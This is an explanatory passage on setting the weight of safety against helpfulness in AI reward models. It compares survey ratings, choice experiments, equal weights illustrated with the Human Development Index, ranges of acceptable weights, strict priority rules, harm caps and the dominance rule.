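In the table, the panel's values stay fixed and only the range of safety scores changes. The swings are in the same points as before.

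| Range of safety scores | Value of safety swing | Value of helpfulness swing | Safety's share of the points | Correct safety weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 180 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | 10 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Safety's share of the points depends on the range, so the same panel could truthfully say that safety matters three times as much as helpfulness (a share of 0.75) or a sixth as much (0.14). The correct weight is 0.57 in both cases. A developer who used 0.75 as the weight in the reward would train the policy towards the cautious painkiller answer, and one who used 0.14 would train it towards the thorough one.

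Using a single weight for safety assumes that equal increases in the safety score have equal value. If moving from 0 to 0.4 prevents deaths and moving from 0.4 to 0.9 only adds useful warnings, no single weight is right for the whole scale, and the developer needs a curve that maps each score to a value.

Another problem with ordinary importance ratings is that people rate nearly everything as important. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a survey in which 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities of AI responses from 0 to 100 and then scored 29,347 responses. The average importance was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factual accuracy and 80.5 for safety. Weights in these proportions would be close to equal, and the ratings don't measure how much safety people would give up for a more useful answer.

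The stated priorities also matched behaviour only in a general way. People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on it, but not to responses with more of the text features the researchers designed to measure it. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the scores. The mismatch may be due to flaws in the researchers' measures as much as to limits in people's self-knowledge. Either way, a developer should hesitate to apply a survey weight for "informative" to a rubric item that counts facts.

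Written comments were more useful. When someone had asked for brevity, whether in that conversation or a previous one, the length of a response counted for less in how they scored it. Concrete requests seem to be a better guide than abstract priorities.

Developers can also infer weights from people's choices. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ on several attributes, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute influenced their choices. People have to accept less of one attribute to get more of another, which a rating scale doesn't require. But the results are again fitted weights, and a developer who pools people who disagree again has to decide how to combine their preferences.

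### Equal weights and published ranges

Equal weights are tempting when no one can defend a particular set, because they are simple and nobody can accuse the designer of rigging them.

The best-known example is the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations Development Programme combines health, education and income with equal weights. Health is life expectancy, scaled between 20 and 85 years. Income per person enters as a logarithm, scaled between $100 and $75,000, so an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. Since 2010 the index has been the cube root of the product of the three scores. If a country has life expectancy $L$ and income $Y$, the extra income that raises the index as much as one more year of life is approximately

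$$\frac{Y \ln(Y/100)}{L - 20}$$

The implied value of a year of life is about $58 per person in a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000, and about $5,200 in one with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000. Few people would defend valuing a year of life ninety times as highly in the rich country. Nobody chose those figures directly; they follow from equal weights, the logarithm and the product. Before 2010 the index was a plain average, which gives about $102 and $5,100 on the same scales. Changing the formula therefore nearly halved the implied value of a year of life in the poor country, although the weights stayed the same.

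OpenAI multiplies helpfulness and safety scores, so the helpfulness needed to offset a small loss of safety also depends on the levels of both. Developers who use equal weights could publish a few of these exchange rates to find out whether anyone would endorse them.

People who build composite indices have learned not to treat equal weights as neutral. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes weights as value judgments whatever method produces them. In *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing*, Decancq and Lugo (2013) review weighting methods based on data, value judgments or both. They argue that facts about how the items are distributed can't by themselves establish how people ought to trade them off.

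A more modest approach is to publish how much the results depend on the weights. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) did this for the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking of countries. They recalculated it many times with different weights and methods to see how far each country's rank moved. A high rank is much better justified if the country stays near the top throughout than if its position varies widely.

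Pan and colleagues turn a range of weights into a rule for judging answers. The developer states which weights are acceptable, and an answer wins only if it has the higher total under all of them. In the painkiller example, A's lead over B with a safety weight of $w$ is

$$0.4(1 - w) - 0.5w = 0.4 - 0.9w$$

If $w$ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, A's lead over B runs from 0.13 to −0.14, so neither wins across the whole range. If $w$ must be between 0.5 and 0.7, B wins throughout, by between 0.05 and 0.23. People who can't agree on a weight may still agree on a range, which is sometimes enough to determine the winner.

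Training still needs a reward for every answer. A developer could average the reward over the range of weights from 0.3 to 0.6, but that is the same as using a weight of 0.45, which puts B ahead by 0.005. In a group of two, GRPO would turn this gap into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as it would for a large gap. Leaving such pairs out of training, or treating them as ties, would better reflect the range.

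Narrowing the range of weights decides more comparisons but adds a risk of contradicting human raters. On one set of human ratings, Pan and colleagues compared stated ranges of weights with a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The ranges decided an extra 2.5% of comparisons. Those extra results contradicted the rater's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the comparisons the stricter rule could decide.

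### Priorities and limits

Some developers would rather not trade any safety for helpfulness. A strict priority rule avoids this trade by comparing answers on safety first and considering helpfulness only when the answers are equally safe. Its appeal is that no amount of useful detail can make up for a dangerous mistake.

On a fine scale, though, safety scores almost never tie, so helpfulness rarely affects the ranking. An answer with 0.91 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness beats one with 0.90 and 0.9. A bare refusal with a perfect safety score beats everything except another perfectly safe answer. The designer can fix this by sorting safety scores into a few bands, but then has to choose the boundaries. A tiny gain in safety outweighs any amount of helpfulness if it crosses a boundary and has no effect if it doesn't.

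Uncertainty causes a similar problem for strict priority. If a judge is 98% sure that one answer is safe and 99% sure that another is, strict priority always favours the second, however much less useful it is. To avoid this, someone still has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

Priorities work better for ranking kinds of instruction than for ranking scores. OpenAI tests its models on a clause of the Model Spec that requires the assistant to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher-authority instruction. This rule settles many conflicts without numbers, but it doesn't determine whether two instructions conflict, and it can't rank two considerations at the same level of authority.

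The other common alternative is to set a limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* capped average harm and maximised helpfulness under that cap. Each limit corresponds to some weight, but people may find a limit much easier to discuss. Physicians and regulators can debate whether one dangerous dose in 10,000 medical answers is acceptable, whereas a safety weight of 0.57 doesn't describe anything they can picture. The developer also has to choose which prompts to average over, because a low overall average can hide a high failure rate among a small group of users.

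The most cautious rule ranks one answer above another only when the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights, but it cannot rank two answers when one is more helpful and the other is safer.

The rule's result also depends on whose scores go into it. When Pan and colleagues applied the rule to a rater's own scores, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of other raters' scores for the same answers, the result contradicted the person's preference in 28.8%. The rule used no weights in either case, so a developer who avoids weights still has to decide who judges whether an answer is safe.
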